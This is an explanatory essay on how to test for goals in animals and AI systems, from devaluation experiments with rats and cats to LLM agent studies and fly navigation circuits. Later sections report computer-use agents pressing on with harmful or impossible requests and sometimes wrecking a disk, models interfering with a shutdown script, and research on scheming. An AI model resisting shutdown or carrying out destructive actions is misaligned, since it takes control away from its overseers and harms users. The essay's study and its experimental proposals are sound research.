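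Later experiments have weakened the case without refuting it. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues tested two hooded crows that had learned to match cards by colour, shape and number. The crows saw a card with two identical shapes and had to choose another card with two identical shapes over one with two different shapes. Neither option repeated anything on the first card. The crows chose correctly on roughly three-quarters of trials, without training on relations between pairs. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik let newly hatched ducklings follow a pair of objects that were either alike or different. About two-thirds of the ducklings then preferred a new pair with the same relation. In 2022 Chloe Weise and colleagues reported that paper wasps could learn a same-or-different rule and apply it to new kinds of stimuli.

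Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could explain all of these by variety, since a pair of identical things has an entropy of 0 and a pair of different things has an entropy of 1. A better test would use patterns with equal variety. The sequences ABA and AAB both contain two items of one kind and one of another, so both have an entropy of about 0.92. In 2016, Michelle Spierings and Carel ten Cate tested birds on such patterns, using song elements as the items. Budgerigars that had learned to tell the patterns apart could still do so with new sounds, while zebra finches relied more on the positions of particular sounds in the patterns they had learned. Variety can't explain the budgerigars' success, but they could have succeeded by noticing whether a sound came twice in a row, which happens in AAB and not in ABA.

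### Combining two goals

Abel and Ho apply the idea of recombination to goals themselves. They think goals have two important properties, though they don't offer these as a strict definition. Goals steer behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them, and they combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will build up the length of her practice runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Outcome devaluation tests whether goals combine with one kind of new knowledge, namely that an outcome has lost its value.

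Combining goals is different from combining the behaviour that each goal produces. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Put the rat at the point (0, 0), the big cheese at (10, 0), the blue cheese at (5, 3) and the pink one at (5, −3). The best paths for the two pairs bend in opposite directions, and each is about 11.7 units long. The average of the two paths is a straight line through (5, 0), which gets the rat to the big cheese but passes 3 units from each small one. If the rat combines the goals before working out a path, it will go to the blue cheese, across to the pink one and on to the big one, a trip of about 17.7 units.

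If a cat picks up two treats on its way to a sunny ledge, that doesn't show that it has combined its goals, because the sight of each treat could trigger a separate detour. A good test needs a situation in which the cat would take the same first step if it had either goal alone, but the opposite step if it had both.

Two cat flaps could provide this. The left one leads along a short passage to a fork, where the cat can go to a dish of tuna or a dish of chicken, but one-way gates stop it from visiting both. The right one leads along a longer passage that goes past both dishes. The owner lets the cat explore each route with the gates working. Then she trains it with only one dish full each day, letting it watch her fill the dish before she unlocks the flaps. Suppose a full dish is worth 10 to the cat, minus 2 for the walk on the left or 5 for the walk on the right. The left flap is then worth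 8 and the right flap 5, so the cat should learn to go left whichever food is out.

On the test day she fills both dishes. A cat that blends its two learned responses will go left, because both of them are "go left". Adding up their stored values increases left's advantage, since left has 8 + 8 = 16 and right has 5 + 5 = 10. But the left flap will bring only one dish, for a total of 8, while the right will bring both, for 20 − 5 = 15. A cat that combines the goals and works out what each flap leads to will go right. The second dish must still be worth more than 3 to the cat after it has eaten the first, so the portions should be small.

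Seeing two full dishes for the first time might make a cat behave unusually. To check this, the owner could fill one dish with tuna and the other with lettuce, which should send the cat left. She could also prop the gate open at the fork and let the cat see this before filling both dishes with food it likes. The shorter route now leads to both dishes, so a cat that combines its goals with new knowledge should go left again.

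As with any new situation, only the cat's first choice counts, so a convincing experiment needs several cats. If a cat that merely blends its responses has a 0.2 probability of turning right, the chance that at least five out of six such cats turn right is 6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 600. A cat that turned left might still have goals, since it may have forgotten the longer passage or not cared much for the second dish.

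## Test a machine by what it does

An experimenter can test a computer program's first choice as often as she likes, whereas a cat gets only one first choice between two flaps. She restores a saved copy before each run, so the program has no memory of the situation. She can change one detail each time, and tiredness or fright can't explain a different result. She may also know exactly which rewards the program received in training.

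A thousand runs of one program still test only one subject, though. They show precisely what that program does, but not whether a second program with the same training would do it too. Outsiders also know only part of the training behind the programs people now argue about most, the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and its makers then adjust it with examples and rewards. A puzzle that looks new to the experimenter may closely resemble one explained on a website in that collection, so a language model could have a vastly longer list of triggers than any cat.

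Unlike a cat, a language model can answer questions about its goals, but its answers are weak evidence by themselves. The model has learned from writing in which people often explain what they want and why, so it can give a sensible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it had a goal. Its answers are more useful as evidence if they help us predict behaviour that we could not predict from the situation alone.

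There is some evidence that a machine's stated goals can match its behaviour. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, compared the behaviour of agents built on language models with the goals they stated at the end of a simulation. The agents had a goal in their standing instructions, and in some settings they had to switch goals partway through. Their stated goals generally matched their behaviour, and when the behaviour drifted further from the instructions, the stated goals tended to drift too. The agents that drifted are more informative, because an agent that had kept to its instructions could have just repeated them. However, a model that continues the pattern of its own recent actions could also describe that pattern accurately. The match suggests that such statements are worth recording, but it doesn't show that a goal produced both the statement and the actions.

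### A score for a mouse and its cheese

In Dennett's intentional stance, we treat a system as having goals if doing so predicts what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It depends on a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The better we can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises this function, the more goal-directed the decision is with respect to it.

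Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and steps towards it or away from it. Let getting the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The calculation imagines a family of mice that all pursue the cheese, but with different degrees of competence. An imaginary mouse steps towards the cheese with probability

P(towards) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures its competence. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues use this form because it assumes as little as possible. Among all the ways of getting the cheese a given share of the time, it picks the most random one.

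The score is how much better the best of these imaginary mice predicts the real mouse than a coin toss would. Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor does the same, which requires β to be about 1.10, and the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.37 nats is about 0.53 bits. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese changes nothing, because half the β then gives the same prediction. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, since β can be negative. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for such a mouse.)

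A lookup table with two entries would also score 0.37 nats, because the calculation uses only how often each choice occurs. One entry is for cheese on the left and the other for cheese on the right, and each gives a nine in ten chance of stepping toward the cheese. The table is a triggered response, with no prediction of what stepping will bring. The score may be a good measure of goals in Dennett's sense, but it can't show whether anything inside the system represents the cheese.

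The score also depends on which goal the researcher proposes. If she allows any utility function, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem, because someone could describe it as wanting to stay exactly where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

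They found a subtler case in a small simulated world with a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to three, the score of an agent that behaved perfectly fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of behaving lead to a wider goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when they used whichever utility function best fit the agent's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the official one predicted its behavior better.

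### What if the action did something else?

A high score describes behaviour only in the situations that were tested. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking at what would happen in other situations. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at the result might think the rock was there to stop the water.

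Their own mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with a probability of 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, these two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should head left.

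Kenton and colleagues can also test whether the mouse cares about being on the right for its own sake. They change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position was only a means to getting cheese. Putting a mesh gate across an open door tests in the same way whether the cat wanted the door open for its own sake.

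Devaluation changes what the outcome is worth, while changing the ice changes what the action does, as in Hershberger's alley. More importantly, in a devaluation test the experimenter observes behaviour before any new feedback, whereas Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about the ice through repeated trials and observe it once its behaviour has settled.

This makes their definition easier to satisfy. A cat whose meowing follows the formula for V would gradually stop meowing if meows no longer opened doors, and would start doing whatever worked instead. It counts as an agent under their definition, even though a devaluation test would show that its meow was a habit.

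The definition also has a strange consequence for machines. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if its heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same goes for most programs that learn from reward. The program stops changing once training ends, so the training process is the agent, not the finished program. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems get much of their apparent purpose from whatever created them. That explanation fits the blue-minimizing robot well.

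A language model is harder to judge because it can respond to new information without further training. An experimenter can tell the model that the command "left" now moves it right or, better, let it infer this from its first few moves. If it compensates at once in many different settings, its behavior is closer to that of the rat in the devaluation experiment. A model trained on text about many games with reversed controls could still have a learned response to this situation, so the reversal should be unusual.

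MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton's procedure requires the researcher to label some variables as the rules of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, and can give a different answer if she describes the same situation without the labels. It also gives only a yes or a no. They admit that their own score may not carry over to new situations, and suggest calculating it again after an intervention. This would help with the lookup table, which would score 0.37 nats on firm ground but would get the cheese only 10% of the time if the ice reversed its steps and nobody rewrote the table.

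### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a machine pursuing the wrong thing is a program that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the program by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

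In training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" had led to the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Making the levels more varied helped. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough to make the program go for coins anywhere.

Success rates can be misleading evidence of a goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program with the usual training got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The difference could have come from the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The same study describes a method that let a program keep learning in the new levels without being told about rewards there. That program went back for a coin in a situation where the ordinary one stayed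 stuck.

The original program may not have had a goal in the stricter sense, though people usually describe it as having learned the wrong one. Two rules, "move right" and "jump if something is in the way", would also take it past the coin to the end of the level. Someone could test this by building levels where the route to the end first goes a long way left. If a program that had never seen such a level took the detour, the two rules would be a poor explanation of its behavior. The original program was a small network that had learned one game, so its failure is not evidence about the language models people use now.

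### Blocks and a useless key

A program can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

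(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so it made sense to average several measurements. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of about 15 cm. A hypothetical model that measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but actually builds towers averaging 16.5 cm, gains 1.5 cm over random choice when it could gain 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, for instance by asking only for the height of one block.

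Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it was building something than when it only had to find the blocks' heights. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Most models scored below the maximum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the hardest tasks their shortfall was so small that it might not be real. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better, but still worse than its abilities allowed.

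Weak goals are only one possible explanation for these models' behavior. Another is that a question about height triggered repeated measuring and a request for a tower triggered stacking. The models may also have been balancing the tower against being brief and finishing promptly, which their makers may have trained them to do. Everitt and colleagues say that they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions. They also tried counting how many measurements a model took before it stopped, but point out that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could reflect habit rather than deliberate effort. Persistence was a poor sign of a goal in Skinner's pigeons for much the same reason.

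All eight models are now old, and the experiment excluded models designed to reason at length before answering because they kept making up the results of their own actions. The results therefore don't show how thoroughly a current model would measure.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a later but fairly small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it written maps of mazes and had it move towards a goal square one step at a time. It did worse when mazes were larger or had more walls. But the researchers found no significant difference in its performance when they rotated a maze, reflected it, or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence against the model relying on memorised routes, which would be unlikely to work in a rotated maze, though there may have been a difference that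 the study didn't detect.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal, which, on its own, looks like choosing a means to an end. But when they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

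The model could see the whole map, so it had no reason to expect a hidden door. Its attraction to the key looks like a learned response, since keys in stories and games are nearly always worth having. This attraction doesn't cancel the evidence from the rotated mazes, because a system can have a goal and still be distracted. The key also didn't clearly hurt performance in the maze with two routes, where the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance. A useful follow-up would be to call the same object a pebble. If the model then stopped going towards it, that would show that the word "key" was the trigger.

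### Agents that carry on regardless

Other language models work directly on a computer, clicking and typing to carry out a user's request. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) report in *Just Do It!?* that these computer-use agents show "blind goal-directedness", meaning that they pursue a request whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They wrote 90 tasks. In some, the harm became visible only partway through, for example when a file the agent had to post online contained a death threat. In others, the request was ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by letting everybody read and change them.

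The test covered nine models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. On average, they set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. The first figure ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models set out on the tasks as readily as the rest but completed few of them, which made them seem safer. Another language model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched people's nearly 94% of the time on a sample of 48.

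The researchers had refined these tasks through many trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often it occurs with ordinary requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Telling an agent to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, lowered the rates but did not solve the problem.

How the agents behaved when they got stuck is relevant to whether they had goals or only triggered responses. One request was to create a swap partition, a reserved area of the disk, of 20,000 gigabytes, far more than the disk could hold. When agents failed to do this through the ordinary menus, they turned to powerful typed commands, and sometimes damaged the disk so badly that the machine would no longer start. We would expect a system with a goal to change methods after a failure. However, instructions for creating swap partitions are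 common on the internet, usually with the same commands in the same order. The word "swap" and an error message could trigger those commands just as a closed door triggers a cat's meow.

The contradictory requests are evidence about which goal an agent had, if it had one. An agent whose goal was to do as the user said would open the files to everybody, while one whose goal was to keep them confidential wouldn't. So the name "blind goal-directedness" is apt only if the goal is to carry out the request. Shayegani and colleagues also observed agents whose actions departed from their written reasoning, which fits neither goal very well.

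A version of devaluation would be more informative. After the first failure, the experimenter could send a message saying that the user has bought a bigger computer and no longer needs the partition. An agent that was trying to provide the partition because the user wanted it should stop, whereas one that was running through a familiar series of commands should carry on for at least a few steps. The message shouldn't contain the word "stop", because that could be a trigger too. The experimenter could also describe an invented tool for making partitions, with a name that appears nowhere on the internet, and see whether the agent tries it once the ordinary menus fail.

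### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard think that attempts to measure goal-directedness have a deeper problem than badly chosen tests. They take MacDermott's mouse and remove the cheese. Wandering at random is now as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other, so nobody can tell whether the mouse is looking for cheese. Then they replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so ending up there doesn't show that the mouse was pursuing it.

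MacDermott's measure is zero in both cases, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard know this but aren't satisfied, because zero is also the highest score any system could get there. But zero seems right if the score measures evidence. Watching a mouse in a maze without cheese gives an observer no evidence about whether it wants cheese, though she can get that evidence by putting the cheese back.

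They also ask how detailed the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or only the protein in it. One can always add another condition, so no measure will cover them all. The same difficulty came up with the cat and the hedge, and the same kind of observation can distinguish any two goals that lead to different behaviour.

Their example with two mice is harder to answer. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other. If the first walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing, and the second should respond differently in each case. The second mouse has to model the first, which is modelling the second, and the calculation soon becomes impossible. This matters for machines because people increasingly run many agents together. But the example shows only that goal-directedness can be extremely hard to compute, as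 next month's weather is, not that it depends on who is looking.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a network doesn't help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can carry out the same goal in so many ways that there is nothing uniform to find. But failing to find a common pattern in the raw weights of these networks doesn't rule out reading a goal from the activity of a single network that has been studied closely.

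Some of Dennett's followers accept only part of this conclusion. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) denies that any observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent, but keeps Dennett's view that whether the intentional stance succeeds is an objective matter. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later worked on the block-tower study, replied that this isn't enough for people worried about dangerous machines, who need to know what a system will do in new circumstances. He argued that past success at predicting a system doesn't explain why the predictions should keep succeeding. jbkjr agreed that expecting them to would require further assumptions about how the system works.

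Shah's point seems the more important one in practice, and it also applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's proposal. They suggest watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence without attributing intentions to them. That is sensible, but someone must still decide which features of the simulation will carry over to the real world, and a hypothesis about goals is one way to decide. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic, and proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one.

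### Apes, scheming and the off switch

The dispute is sharpest over whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They see the same dangers in research on scheming and recommend steps to avoid them.

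Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee, learned signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. When Herbert Terrace, who led the project, reviewed the video recordings, he found that much of Nim's signing followed or copied what his teachers had just signed. They had been cueing him without noticing, as the people who questioned the horse Clever Hans had done. An experimenter who writes a story about a threatened AI system and asks a language model to continue it may also be giving cues. The story supplies a motive and an opportunity, and the model was trained on many stories that end with a machine fighting back.

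This is a reason to run better experiments, not to assume that scheming never happens. "It is only continuing the story" is as vague as "it has just learned to do that" until someone specifies which parts of the story trigger the behaviour. Anecdotes are also less of a problem with machines than with apes, because an experimenter can run the same scene hundreds of times with one sentence changed. Denying that a machine has goals can also be a mistake, of the kind Andrews and Huss call anthropectomy. A harmful action does the same damage whether it comes from a goal or a triggered response. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to agents in a real incident, so the question now applies to real events as well as invented scenes.

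The argument over shutdown shows what better experiments might look like. In some experiments, language models working through a set of tasks interfered with a script that was about to switch them off. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves. They may instead have had conflicting instructions, to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and put the tasks first. Or training may have rewarded them so often for getting past obstacles in computer code that the script triggered the same response.

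The goal of finishing tasks is easy to confuse with the goal of staying on, because a model can finish its tasks only while it is running. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it will seem at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. A model that cared only about its tasks would therefore look as though it also wanted to stay on, so the experimenter has to separate the two goals.

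| What the experimenter changes | Self-preservation | Conflicting instructions | Triggered by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes only after the last task | Interferes | Allows it | Interferes |
| The instructions clearly put the shutdown first | Interferes | Allows it | Interferes |
| The shutdown uses an unfamiliar procedure, which the instructions explain | Interferes | Interferes | Allows it |

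These predictions assume that a single explanation accounts for all of the model's behaviour. A model might value staying on somewhat but value following a clear instruction more. It would then allow the shutdown in the second row, even though the first explanation was partly true, but it would still interfere in the first row if nobody had told it which mattered more. A scheming model might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, and the table can't rule that out. If that is a serious possibility, the experimenter needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to do.

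## Look inside the brain or the network

A language model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, but it presumably has much less control over its internal activity. Looking inside could also help with an animal like the one Bennett imagined, in which thousands of separate mechanisms would produce the same behaviour that a goal would. Neuroscientists can record and disrupt small groups of brain cells, and computer scientists can read and change every number in a network. Before they start, they need to say what would count as finding a goal.

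### What a goal representation has to do

Suppose that some activity appears in the cat's brain whenever it meows at the back door. To count as a representation of being outside, that activity should meet four conditions:

- It carries information about the outcome, so it differs between a cat that wants to be outside and one that wants its supper.
- The brain uses it in selecting what to do.
- It can be wrong or unfulfilled. It can last while the cat is still indoors, even if the cat never gets out.
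- Changing it changes behaviour in the predicted direction. If an experimenter could switch the activity from "outside" to "supper", the cat should leave the door and go to its bowl.

A good experiment would make this last change with the cat in several places. Activity that only triggers a movement, such as turning left, will produce that movement wherever the cat is, but activity that stands for supper should make the cat go to its bowl, even if that means turning left from one room and right from another.

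### Why reading the activity is not enough

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a given piece of information from recorded activity. A successful probe meets only the condition about information, as a tiny invented network shows. The network steers a mouse and has two internal units, h₁ and h₂. Both are +1 when there is cheese on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The mouse steps left if the output is positive and right if it is negative, where

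output = 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe that reads either h₁ or h₂ will get the position of the cheese right every time. But the output doesn't depend on h₂, so reversing h₂ makes no difference, while reversing h₁ sends the mouse the wrong way. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show which unit the network uses.

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If the activity contains a map of a maze, a large enough probe could learn to solve the maze, and the experimenter would then credit the network with the probe's plan. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as well, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

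To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers need to intervene by changing its activity directly and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. In a common method called patching, they copy activity from a run with one input into a run with another.

### Ramsey's firing pin

Reversing h₁ changes what the mouse does, but h₁ may only link a smell to a step. The philosopher William Ramsey raised this problem more generally in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey argued that many of the states that neuroscientists and network researchers call representations are only relays of this kind. Anyone who calls a state a representation should therefore say what it does that a relay doesn't.

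One reply to Ramsey's challenge is to describe the job a representation does. Ramsey allowed that maps do more than relay, since their users can consult them in place of the ground. A goal representation does a different job. It stays the same while the situation changes, so that the system can compare the two and act on the difference. The unit h₁ can't do that job, because it changes whenever the cheese moves. This reply works only for states that do such a job, and Ramsey may well be right about many of the others.

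### Damaging the rat's striatum

Outcome devaluation experiments had already distinguished goal-directed action from habit in rats' behaviour. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine asked whether the two depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

In a 2004 study, researchers damaged the outer part of the striatum in some rats and gave others a sham operation. All the rats then learned to press a lever for sugar on a timed schedule, which usually produces habits. The researchers then made half the rats ill after eating sugar, and these rats ate less of it afterwards, whether or not they had brain damage. When the lever no longer delivered anything, the sham-operated rats that had been made ill pressed as much as those that had not, but illness reduced pressing in the rats with damage to the outer striatum. In a second experiment,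 rats with damage to the inner striatum kept pressing after being made ill, as the sham-operated rats did. Damage to the outer part had apparently prevented the habit from forming, so the rats' pressing still depended on how much they valued the sugar.

The same three researchers and Sean Ostlund reported the opposite effect in 2005. They taught rats to press two levers for two different foods. After damage to the rear of the inner striatum, the rats no longer favoured the lever for the food they still wanted. They also stopped adjusting their presses when one food came just as often without pressing. Damage to the front of the inner striatum had neither effect. In another experiment, when the researchers temporarily switched off the rear part with a drug, the rats again ignored the foods' values, though they could still tell the levers apart and the foods apart.

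The two studies together are much stronger evidence than either alone. If damage had only ever made rats less sensitive to devaluation, one could argue that it made them worse at learning in general. But that doesn't easily explain why damage to a neighbouring area makes them more sensitive.

These studies show that goal-directed pressing needs the inner striatum, but removing an area doesn't show what its cells represent. The inner striatum may represent the expected outcome, or it may pass on a signal that depends on an outcome represented elsewhere. To show that a state in this area stands for sugar, an experimenter would have to change the activity there so that the rat started working for the other food.

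### The direction a fly is trying to go

Researchers have done something close to this with fruit flies. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) report brain recordings from flies walking on a floating ball. As a fly turned, a bright bar moved around it like a distant landmark. Flies in this set-up often hold a straight course for hundreds of body lengths, and different flies choose different directions.

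A fly's brain contains compass cells, whose activity forms a peak that shifts as the fly turns. Mussells Pires and colleagues found another group, called FC2 cells, whose activity also forms a peak. While a fly is on course, its heading and its goal are the same, so recordings can't show whether a peak follows the heading or the goal. The researchers therefore abruptly moved the bar by 90°, as if the fly had suddenly turned, and held it there for two seconds. They looked at trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, since its goal had probably not changed. In 14 such trials with five flies, the compass peak moved by about 90° on average. In 17 trials with seven other flies, the FC2 peak on average stayed where it was.

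They then used a laser to activate FC2 cells in one of two places, which were expected to correspond to goals almost 180° apart. In the 16 flies with light-sensitive FC2 cells, the headings the flies settled on differed by an average of 166° depending on which place was activated. In ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein, the headings for the two places overlapped much more. Flies that started further from the predicted heading also took longer to reach it, as one would expect if the cells specified a direction to face rather than a particular turn.

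Other cells, the 24 PFL3 cells, do cause turns. They receive both the heading signal and the goal signal. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated the cells' endings on one side of the brain, flies usually turned toward that side.

A simplified version of the comparison uses the 67.5° shift in Westeinde and colleagues' model. Let H be the heading and G the goal, both measured clockwise. The right-hand PFL3 cells compare the goal with a direction 67.5° clockwise from the heading, and the left-hand cells compare it with a direction 67.5° anticlockwise. The turning signal is the difference:

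turn = cos(G − H − 67.5°) − cos(G − H + 67.5°) ≈ 1.85 sin(G − H)

If the goal is 40° to the right, this gives 0.89 − (−0.30), or about 1.19, and the fly turns right. If the fly faces its goal, the signal is zero and it walks straight on. (In the real cells, the relation between input and activity is curved, but the principle is the same.)

The formula also gives zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so the fly could get stuck there. But Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn fast when they face the wrong way. Another group of cells, PFL2, is most active at that point. Activating these cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction. This is enough to get a fly unstuck, because turning left or right works equally well from that position.

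A memory test showed that flies can hold a heading after its cause has gone. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at a fly for 30 seconds from one of six directions, and the fly turned to face it. When they switched off the air and jumped the bar by 180°, the fly usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with disabled compass cells still faced the wind while it blew, but did not return to that direction afterwards. Facing a blowing wind could be a triggered response, but returning to its direction later requires something in the fly that lasts after the wind stops. Disabling about ten of the 24 PFL3 cells had a smaller effect, and those flies held between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six directions, roughly as the model predicted.

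A fly can also keep following a stored heading after its target is gone. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026), flies followed the edge of a band of vinegar smell by repeatedly leaving it and coming back. In one experiment, the researchers removed a slanted band after ten minutes, while the fly was outside it. The 11 flies tested kept heading in the direction that had previously brought them back to the smell, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last met it. In related experiments, the FC2 cells signalled the direction back to the edge while the flies were outside the band.

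It is less clear that FC2 activity stores the goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues noticed that the peak of activity sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course seemed unchanged, so the memory of the goal may lie in the connections that drive these cells. Both teams also inferred a fly's goal from the course it kept, which would make the argument circular if they had only recorded the cells' activity. The laser experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters chose the goal.

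### A goal or a setting?

The FC2 signal meets all four conditions fairly well, but so does the dial of a thermostat. The dial carries information about a temperature, the thermostat uses that information, the room may never get that warm, and turning the dial up makes the heater run. Meeting the four conditions therefore doesn't guarantee a goal in the demanding sense, in which a system selects actions because they lead to the outcome. Westeinde and colleagues compare the fly's circuit to a servomechanism, a device that holds something at a set angle, and the stored heading may be just a set value in feedback control.

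A fly sets its own goal heading from experience and can replace it within minutes, whereas somebody else sets a thermostat. But the fly's circuit doesn't have to predict what a left turn will do. Its wiring converts a goal on the left into a left turn, and evolution presumably selected this wiring because left turns bring flies round to the left.

An experiment like Hershberger's with the chicks could test this by making each left turn on the ball move the bar as a right turn normally does. If the compass cells follow the bar, the steering formula changes sign, and the fly should turn away from its goal and towards the opposite direction. A fly that could learn where its turns lead would eventually correct for this, unlike one with only the steering circuit.

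Another test would change whether the vinegar is attractive to the fly. A fly could learn the way back to a band of vinegar and then, somewhere else, get shocks whenever it smelled vinegar. If it still headed for where the band had been, its heading would be a set value that no longer depended on whether the vinegar was worth reaching. Until someone reports results from tests like these, "set value" seems the better description. The fly represents a direction to keep, but there is no good evidence yet that it also represents the vinegar as the reason for keeping it.

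### A network that plans where to push boxes

In the computer game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and a careless early move can ruin the level. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. Nobody had given it the rules or a procedure for searching through moves.

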